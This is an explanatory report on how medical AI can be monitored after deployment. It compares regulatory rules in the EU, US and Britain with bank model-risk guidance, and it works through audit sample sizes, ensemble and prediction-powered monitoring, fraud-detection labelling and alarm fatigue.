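Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to check every output before use. Article 26 requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

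Several of these requirements match the conditions that helped the child-welfare hotline workers correct wrong scores. The main missing condition is independent judgement, since Article 14 would allow a radiologist to see the model's answer before looking at the film. Green's evidence on training also suggests that knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

Neither article applies to medical AI yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, manufacturers of medical AI in the EU must follow the general surveillance and incident-reporting rules for medical devices.

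The AI Act also has an equivalent of the PCCP. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements, unless the provider defined the change at the first assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition has to be, so a manufacturer can't be sure that a plan written for the FDA would satisfy a European assessor.

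Great Britain's new surveillance rules for medical devices took effect on 16 June 2025. Each manufacturer must run a surveillance system under a written plan, report serious incidents within 15 days at most, and report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents. The last duty is useful because it covers trends rather than single cases, but the X-ray model's additional misses will affect the trend only if someone recognizes them as incidents.

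The rules differ in whether they require detection, human review or both:

| Rule | Does it require detection of worse performance? | Does it require human review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US PCCP | No | No |
| US incident reporting | No, only reports of events that someone has noticed | No |
| US Section 522 order | Yes, if the FDA's order covers performance | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Yes, by a method that the provider chooses | No |
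| EU AI Act, Article 14 | In part, since overseers must be able to notice anomalies | It requires that people can oversee the system, not that they check every output |
| Great Britain's 2025 rules | In part, through surveillance and trends in incidents | No |

### Model-risk rules for banks

Banks have worked under broader rules for longer. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It covered any quantitative model a bank relied on, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. US bank supervisors replaced it with revised guidance in April 2026. In the UK, similar principles from the Prudential Regulation Authority have been in force since May 2024.

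The 2011 guidance called for both detection and review. Banks were to monitor each model continuously, verify its data and code, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. People who had not built the model and had no stake in it were to examine it critically, a practice the guidance called "effective challenge". Banks were also to review each model at least once a year to decide whether it needed more work.

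The most useful idea for medicine was that banks should record when staff overrode a model and analyse how those decisions turned out. If staff overrode it often, or if their overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. Reviewing cases in this way also produces data for monitoring, as a combined tally of the X-ray readers' corrections would. None of the medical rules described here explicitly requires hospitals to keep such a tally.

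Monitoring is in some ways easier for a bank than for a hospital. A bank can see whether each borrower repays, so it gets labels without paying experts, although they arrive late and only for the loans it granted. It also often controls both the model and the outcome data. In medicine, the manufacturer can change the model but the hospital has the diagnoses, so a duty on the manufacturer alone may achieve little unless hospitals share their data. Supervisors also regularly examine large banks, whereas no regulator routinely inspects how a hospital monitors its AI.

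A bank can follow the rules and still notice a failing model too late, because defaults can take a year or more to appear and the loans it makes in the meantime may already be bad. The comparison shows that regulators can ask for monitoring, independent review and analysis of overrides together, but it doesn't measure how many failures this prevents.

### The FDA's 2026 proposal for generative AI

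Generative AI makes these problems harder because a product can answer open-ended questions and may give different answers to the same one. The Congressional Research Service says that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate these devices and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is not guidance and imposes no requirements.

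According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, the FDA is considering a process similar to how doctors qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety, like board exams. The manufacturer would then confirm the device's performance in clinical conditions, which it could do by running the device on past cases, or on live cases without showing anyone the output. The riskiest devices might need a randomized trial.

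Risk would depend on how independently the device acts and on how much harm a wrong answer could do. For example, prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

The most controversial idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale, in return for more monitoring afterwards. National Law Review describes three possible kinds of monitoring:

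- Manufacturers could repeat the performance tests, which would be a form of replay.
- Clinicians could audit samples of real answers.
- Manufacturers could watch for signs that the product is becoming less reliable.

The case for the exchange is that no test before sale can cover everything people will ask. Many of these devices will also depend on another company's language model, so the product may change after sale without any action by its manufacturer. A PCCP can't cover a change that the manufacturer neither planned nor knows about. If the tests before sale soon go out of date, repeating them adds more protection than making them longer. Patients would also get useful products sooner.

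The main argument against it is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a device gives 1,000 answers a day, and the FDA authorizes it without knowing whether 1% or 2% of the answers contain a serious error. Clinicians review 100 random answers a month. By the sample-size formula used for the X-ray model, they need about 800 answers to distinguish the two rates, which takes eight months. If the true rate is 2%, the device will have given about 2,400 more answers with serious errors by then than it would have at 1%.

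The manufacturer could have had clinicians review 800 answers before sale, for the same amount of work and without exposing any patients. Whether that would have worked as well depends on how closely the test questions resemble real ones. Running the device on live cases with its output hidden would solve much of this problem for a product that doctors use. It would work less well for a chatbot, because a patient's next question depends on the chatbot's last answer.

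The exchange also depends on monitoring being done, and the record so far gives little reason to assume it will be. Incident reports miss gradual decline, and the FDA has said it can't greatly expand the surveillance it orders. Many hospitals lack the staff to monitor the tools they already have. The FDA acknowledges in the paper that patients who use a device directly are even less likely than doctors to recognize a wrong answer.

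Accepting more uncertainty seems reasonable for a device that only gives information to a doctor, if the manufacturer must start monitoring on the first day and the FDA can suspend sales when results are late or poor. It is much harder to justify for a device that acts without supervision, because a serious error could injure a patient before any sample reaches a reviewer. The FDA would also have to set the size of the monthly sample as a condition of authorization. With 1,000 reviewed answers a month instead of 100, the clinicians in the example would have their result in about 24 days, after about 240 additional serious errors.

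## Using automated monitoring and human review together

Experts can read only so many cases, which limits how quickly an audit can find a fault. Software can help by signaling when to audit, choosing which cases experts review, or estimating the error rate itself and using a few human labels to correct the estimate.

### An alarm that triggers an audit

The simplest combination works like this:

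1. Software runs cheap checks all the time, such as range checks, distribution tests and counts of how often the model runs.
2. When a check raises an alarm, someone looks for an obvious cause, such as a new scanner or a broken data feed.
3. If they still can't tell whether the model has become worse, experts audit recent cases.
4. The hospital keeps, suspends or repairs the model, and adjusts the check if the alarm was false.

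Suppose the hospital acts only if both the alarm and the audit indicate a fault. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a fault, and their errors are independent, requiring both lowers the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% but also lowers the chance of detecting a fault to 64%.

The hospital can regain some of the lost detection by making the first check more sensitive, since a false alarm at that stage leads only to an audit. But a full audit of the chest X-ray model's sensitivity takes about 690 random films. Reading 10 films every day adds up to 3,650 a year, about as many as five audits. If alarms trigger more than five audits a year, waiting for them saves no work over daily reading, and the hospital would still miss pure concept drift.

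The main advantage of an alarm is speed. Suppose a new X-ray machine lowers the model's sensitivity to 80%, and a rule on image headers flags the machine on its first day. If experts then label all 200 films each day, they need about 3.5 days to confirm the fault, compared with 69 days if they label only 10 a day.

### Mayo Clinic's 17 radiology algorithms

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, combines automated monitoring with human review. Its radiology department uses 17 algorithms that its own staff developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Twelve outline organs or other structures on scans, and five process images.

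The team began monitoring the algorithms in earnest in spring 2024. Software emails IT staff when an algorithm crashes or uses too much memory. Weekly charts track run counts, failures, scanner settings and patient characteristics, and an alert appears if the data include a new scanner model or a value outside the range seen before. People check the output of every algorithm and can file a ticket when they find an error. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm with the people who use it.

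The paper describes four problems that monitoring helped to solve:

| Signal | Cause that staff found | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres fell to zero | A changed scan description, so the software no longer sent the scans to the algorithm | Staff ran the algorithm on request until they had corrected the routing rule |
| Weekly runs of an algorithm that outlines the prostate fell to zero | Changes to the technical systems that made routing impossible | The hospital retired the algorithm, since another model was available |
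| Recorded responses to body-composition results rose sharply | A new user who was responding to the wrong algorithm's results | The team improved its training materials |
| An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more often | Large images with thin slices, mostly from new CT scanners | The team excluded such images and developed a new model |

The artery algorithm best illustrates why a hospital might want both safeguards. The specialists who correct its outlines had been filing tickets, but each failure looked unique until the team pooled the cases in the 2024 annual review. Many came from photon-counting CT scanners, a new type. The algorithm failed mainly on images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, so the scanners themselves were not the cause.

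These failures also slowed the work. The specialists took a median of 19 minutes per case with the algorithm's outline and 44 minutes without it, and a failing run often lasted over an hour before it stopped. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%, so a chart of the average alone would have made the problem look minor.

In all four cases, the algorithm did not run, it crashed, or a user misunderstood the display. None involved an algorithm that kept running and gave plausible wrong answers, as the X-ray fault would cause. Run counts can't detect such a fault. Cook and colleagues rely on people to find wrong outputs, but the system records no formal response from the reviewer for nine of the 17 algorithms. For three others, it saves the corrected outlines, which staff can compare with the originals. This gives the hospital labels as a by-product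 of ordinary work.

The paper gives no detection delays or false alarm rates. It reports that before 2024 radiologists were often the ones who noticed missing results, which delayed their reports, and that the team can now find such problems first. This is the team's own account, but it is believable for faults as visible as a run count of zero. Mayo could also fix the problems itself because it had built the algorithms, while a hospital using a commercial product might have to wait for the supplier.

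### A second model that selects doubtful cases

An audit tells the hospital about the model, but it usually comes too late for the patients in the sample. A second model can direct a reviewer to a doubtful case before anyone acts on it. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford policy brief from May, summarize their 2025 study of such a system for detecting bleeding in the brain. Their ensemble monitoring model works as follows:

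1. The hospital's AI product reads a head CT scan and reports whether it shows a bleed.
2. Five other models, which have different designs but do the same task, read the same scan.
3. Software calculates how many of the five agree with the product, from 0% (none) to 100% (all).
4. The radiologist sees whether this level of agreement calls for more, similar or less confidence in the product's answer.
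5. The radiologist accepts the answer, looks more closely or asks for a second opinion.

The method needs only the product's answers, so unlike D3M it works with commercial software whose workings are secret.

The researchers tested the method on nearly 3,000 scans and weighed the errors that alerts could catch against the false alerts. When the product reported a bleed, the benefits of alerts substantially outweighed the false alerts, regardless of how common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed, alerts helped modestly if bleeds were common, but if bleeds were rare, the false alerts often outweighed the benefits.

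For the chest X-ray model, alerts are least efficient on the unflagged films, where all of the fault's additional misses are. On an ordinary day, half of the model's 36 flags are wrong, so a doubtful flag is often a real error, but only 2 of the 164 unflagged films are misses. If a second model selects 20% of the unflagged films, and these contain 80% of the misses, the reader gets about 33 alerts a day, of which 1 or 2 are real misses. After the fault, about 3 are real and some 30 are still false.

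Reviewing the selected films may still be worthwhile. If readers correctly diagnosed every one, they would find 48 of the 60 cases that the X-ray model misses in an ordinary month, with about 20 careful readings for each case found. It is unclear whether radiologists would keep up that care, and the brief does not describe a trial in which they used the alerts.

According to the brief, the method can also identify worsening performance in real time. This is plausible if the fault makes the models disagree more often, but the brief's results concern uncertainty about individual scans. A rise in disagreement would also need a follow-up audit, because it could be caused by an increase in patients whose scans are harder to interpret.

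A hospital would need labelled scans to train the five models for each new use. Performance improved little beyond about a quarter of the training data, and four or five models worked best. Performance also differed by patients' gender, age and race, which the researchers think happened because the training data under-represented some groups or differed from the test data. An unusual patient might therefore get a less reliable check from both systems.

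A simpler option is to use the first model's own confidence score. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, which also concerns brain bleeds, treated results with a confidence below 60% as suspicious. This would have sent 73 more scans (2.46%) to radiologists and reduced the number of missed bleeds from 19 to 16. The additional work is small, but most of the missed bleeds had confidence scores high enough to pass, and the check would not catch a fault that makes a model confidently wrong.

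### How many films a selective audit needs

The hospital can also use the second model to choose films for an audit. With the same assumption, that 20% of unflagged films contain 80% of the misses, the share of selected films that turn out to be misses is:

- before the fault, 1.6 / 32.8 = 4.88%
- after the fault, 3.2 / 33.2 = 9.64%

For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the sample-size formula gives:

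n = [(1.645 · √(0.0488 × 0.9512) + 0.842 · √(0.0964 × 0.9036)) / (0.0964 − 0.0488)]² ≈ 160

At 10 films a day, the audit takes 16 days, compared with 69 days for 690 random films. Nearly all of the saving comes from the second model. If the hospital only excluded the flagged films and sampled the rest at random, it would still need about 680 films.

The drawback of this saving is that the audit counts misses per film instead of measuring sensitivity. In the bad winter, when disease is twice as common, the share of misses among selected films rises to about 11%, so the audit raises a false alarm. To prevent this, the hospital can compare the misses with the cases that radiologists confirm among the flagged films. On an ordinary day there are 18 confirmed cases and 1.6 selected misses, so confirmed cases make up 92% of the total (18/19.6). This figure stays at 92% in the bad winter but drops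 to 83% after the fault.

A more serious problem arises if the fault affects both models. Suppose the second model still selects 80% of the kind of films that the first model has always missed, but finds fewer of the new misses:

| Share of the new misses that the second model selects | Misses among selected films after the fault | Films to audit | Days at 10 a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 9.6% | 160 | 16 |
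| 50% | 7.8% | 390 | 39 |
| 37% | 7.0% | 690 | 69 |
| 20% (no better than chance) | 6.0% | 2,340 | 234 |
| None | 4.8% | No number is enough | Never |

If the second model selects less than about 37% of the new misses, the hospital would do better choosing films at random. If it selects none, the share of misses among the selected films stays almost the same, so the audit suggests no problem even though the number of missed cases has doubled. The hospital can't tell from the selected films alone which row describes its situation.

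It can protect itself by drawing 5 of its 10 daily films from the selected group and 5 from the other unflagged films. Before the fault, only about 3 in 1,000 films in that second group are misses, so even a few new ones stand out.

With the total chance of a false alarm still at 5%, the hospital could expect an alarm after about 40 days if the second model finds most of the new misses, and after 60 to 70 days if it finds few or none. That is slower than a selective audit that works, but at worst about as fast as a random audit.

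### Human labels that correct a machine's estimate

A second model can also supply provisional answers for films that nobody has labelled. If the hospital estimated the error rate from these answers alone, the second model's mistakes would bias the estimate. Zhang and colleagues propose prediction-powered monitoring, which uses a small random sample of human labels to measure and remove this bias.

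Count a loss of 1 when the deployed model is wrong and 0 when it is right. In each period the hospital has n films with human labels and N without. The estimate combines three averages:

R̂ = η · A + B − η · C

- A is the deployed model's average loss on the N unlabelled films, scored against the second model's answers.
- B is its average loss on the n labelled films, scored against the human labels.
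- C is its average loss on the same n films, scored against the second model's answers.

The number η sets how much weight the machine's answers get. If η is 0, only the human labels count.

For example, suppose the hospital labels 100 random films and leaves 1,900 unlabelled. The second model disagrees with the deployed model on 15% of the unlabelled films and 16% of the labelled ones. Judged by the human labels, the deployed model is wrong on 11% of the labelled films. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 0.15 + 0.11 − 0.16 = 0.10. The method lowers the estimate from 11% to 10% because the labelled sample, by chance, has a slightly higher share of films on which the models disagree.

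A and C measure the same quantity on two random samples, so on average they cancel and leave B, which is unbiased. This is true however bad the second model is, as long as the hospital sets η before it sees that period's data. A better second model makes the estimate less variable. Write u for the true loss on a film and ũ for the loss according to the second model. The variance of the estimate is:

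η² Var(ũ) / N + [Var(u) + η² Var(ũ) − 2η Cov(u, ũ)] / n

The value of η that makes this smallest is:

η* = Cov(u, ũ) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(ũ)]

With this value, the variance is 1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N) times the variance from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between u and ũ. If the hospital labels 10 of its 200 films a day, the estimate is as precise as one from about 13 human labels alone when ρ is 0.5, and about 25 when ρ is 0.8.

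The method then calculates a lower confidence limit for the running risk and an upper limit for the original risk. It raises an alarm when the first exceeds the second by more than the tolerance. The limits account for repeated checking, so the hospital can check the result every day.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with one that uses only human labels. In one test they added more and more noise to small photographs, and in another they gave a language model harder questions. Each step supplied 1 labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones:

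| Test | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with machine answers added | Reduction in delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 | 20% |
| Language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 | 12% |

A method without human labels raised no alarm in the photograph test. In the language-model test, stronger second models helped more. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

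The false alarm rate in the language-model test stayed below its 15% target. Zhang and colleagues report no measured rate for the label-only method, which has the same theoretical guarantee. Their main experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital. A stricter limit would make both methods slower to raise an alarm.

These savings are useful but modest, and the paper shows that the method can also be slower than using labels alone. With η = 1, a single estimate can lie between −1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, and the confidence limits have to allow for the wider range. If the second model is uninformative, the wider limits slow the method more than that model's answers speed it up. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by recalculating η from recent data, so that a poor second model gets less weight.

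The method therefore handles a fault that affects both models better than a selective audit does. The human labels come from random films, so they include new misses that the second model classifies as healthy. The hospital loses the saving but can still detect the fault. The same is true of concept drift if the labels are up to date. The method doesn't provide this protection if the labels come only from flagged films, or from readers who copy the model's answer.

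The running risk can also be slow to reveal a new fault because it averages over all the time since deployment. Suppose the X-ray model misses 10% of diseased films for two years and then 20%, and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. The average passes 12% only after the fault has lasted six months, by which time the model has missed about 360 additional cases. The hospital could restart the average regularly, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

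### What fraud investigators' labels leave out

Card companies have combined models and human review for years. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system, based on one in routine use, in which a model chooses every case that people check. Automatic rules first block obviously suspicious payments. The model then scores the authorized ones, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards to ask whether the payments were genuine. The answers become labels for updating the model.

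Nobody checks most of the other payments. If the cardholder doesn't dispute a payment within a set time, such as a month, the company assumes it was genuine. The recent labels therefore come only from payments that the model rated as risky. If criminals adopt a method that the model rates as safe, the investigators' labels won't show it, and the company has to wait for customers to complain. Frauds that customers overlook enter the data as genuine payments.

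Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the older, more complete labels, then combined their predictions. They tested the approach on more than 75 million payments from three years. Training the models separately keeps the many old labels from outweighing the few recent ones, but recent payments that nobody checked still have no labels.

Reviewers can also check random cases, but when fraud is rare, it takes many random checks to find one. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used 12 million payments from 60 days, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could make 100 checks a day. Detection was significantly worse when 5 of the 100 checks went to random payments than when all of them went to the riskiest. This is unsurprising because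 5 random checks a day would find a fraud about once every 100 days.

The most successful strategy kept all 100 checks for the riskiest payments and added 1,000 random unchecked payments a day to the training data, labeled "genuine". This improved the precision of the top 100 alerts by 5.84%. Assuming that unchecked cases are fine can be a sensible way to train a model when almost all of them are, but it is useless for monitoring misses because every miss is then labeled as a correct answer.

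Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a system can miss concept drift in cases very different from the ones people check, and that random checks are better at finding it. Their own 60-day experiment counted the frauds the system caught, so it was better at measuring the detections lost to random checks than the protection those checks offer against a new kind of fraud. Random checks are also more worthwhile for the X-ray model because one film in ten shows disease, so an auditor learns something useful much more often than in fraud detection.

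### Alarm fatigue and shared blind spots

Combining safeguards usually creates more alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may start ignoring alerts if too many are false. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) says that alerts must be precise to avoid alarm fatigue.

Radiologists have similar complaints. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who had used an FDA-cleared product for detecting brain bleeds. Twenty-two agreed that the time they spent on false alerts outweighed the product's benefits, and fewer than one in five found false alerts acceptably rare. Only about one in ten said the product shortened their reading time, although more thought it might help them avoid missing subtle bleeds on busy shifts. The survey collected opinions and did not measure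 reading times or errors.

The radiologists were also much more willing to trust the product when it agreed with them. A second model is useful mainly when it disagrees, so radiologists may be most inclined to dismiss its most valuable alerts. The hospital could reduce interruptions by sending the selected films to an audit later in the day, but a patient with a missed diagnosis might have gone home by then.

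Additional checks also protect patients less than expected from their separate success rates if they fail on the same cases. After the X-ray fault, the model misses about 120 diseased films a month. Suppose readers catch 75% of these and a second model selects 80%. If the two fail independently, 5% of the 120 films escape both, or 6 a month. If the readers also miss every film that the second model overlooks, 24 escape.

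The Stanford results suggest that assuming independence would be too optimistic. When the ensemble was wrong, the scan typically showed a very subtle bleed or something that closely resembled one, and such scans are difficult for radiologists too. The five models also receive the same image, so a scanner fault can affect all of them despite their different designs. They would be more independent if they used different information, such as laboratory results or a later scan.

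### Comparing the safeguards directly

None of the studies of combined designs compared monitoring alone, human review alone and the two together on the same faults, so they do not show which a hospital should choose. Zhang and colleagues compared statistical monitors with one another, Carcillo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which payments to check, and Cook and colleagues described one programme without a comparison group. Fang and colleagues estimated the value of alerts for individual scans.

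A hospital could use stored films to compare automated monitoring and human review with a combination of the two. It would introduce faults with known starting dates, such as altered images or wrong patient ages, and give the same films to three teams. One team would have only automated monitors, one only human readers, and one both. The hospital would then compare how long the teams took to detect the faults, how many false alarms they raised, and how many diseased films were missed before each alarm.

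The readers shouldn't know when a fault begins, and most sessions should contain none, because readers who expect a fault will be more alert than in ordinary work. The two teams with readers should have the same number of expert hours, so that the combined team can't do better just because its readers had more time. The trial would then show whether software helps people use their time better, and whether the gain justifies the cost of building and maintaining the monitors.
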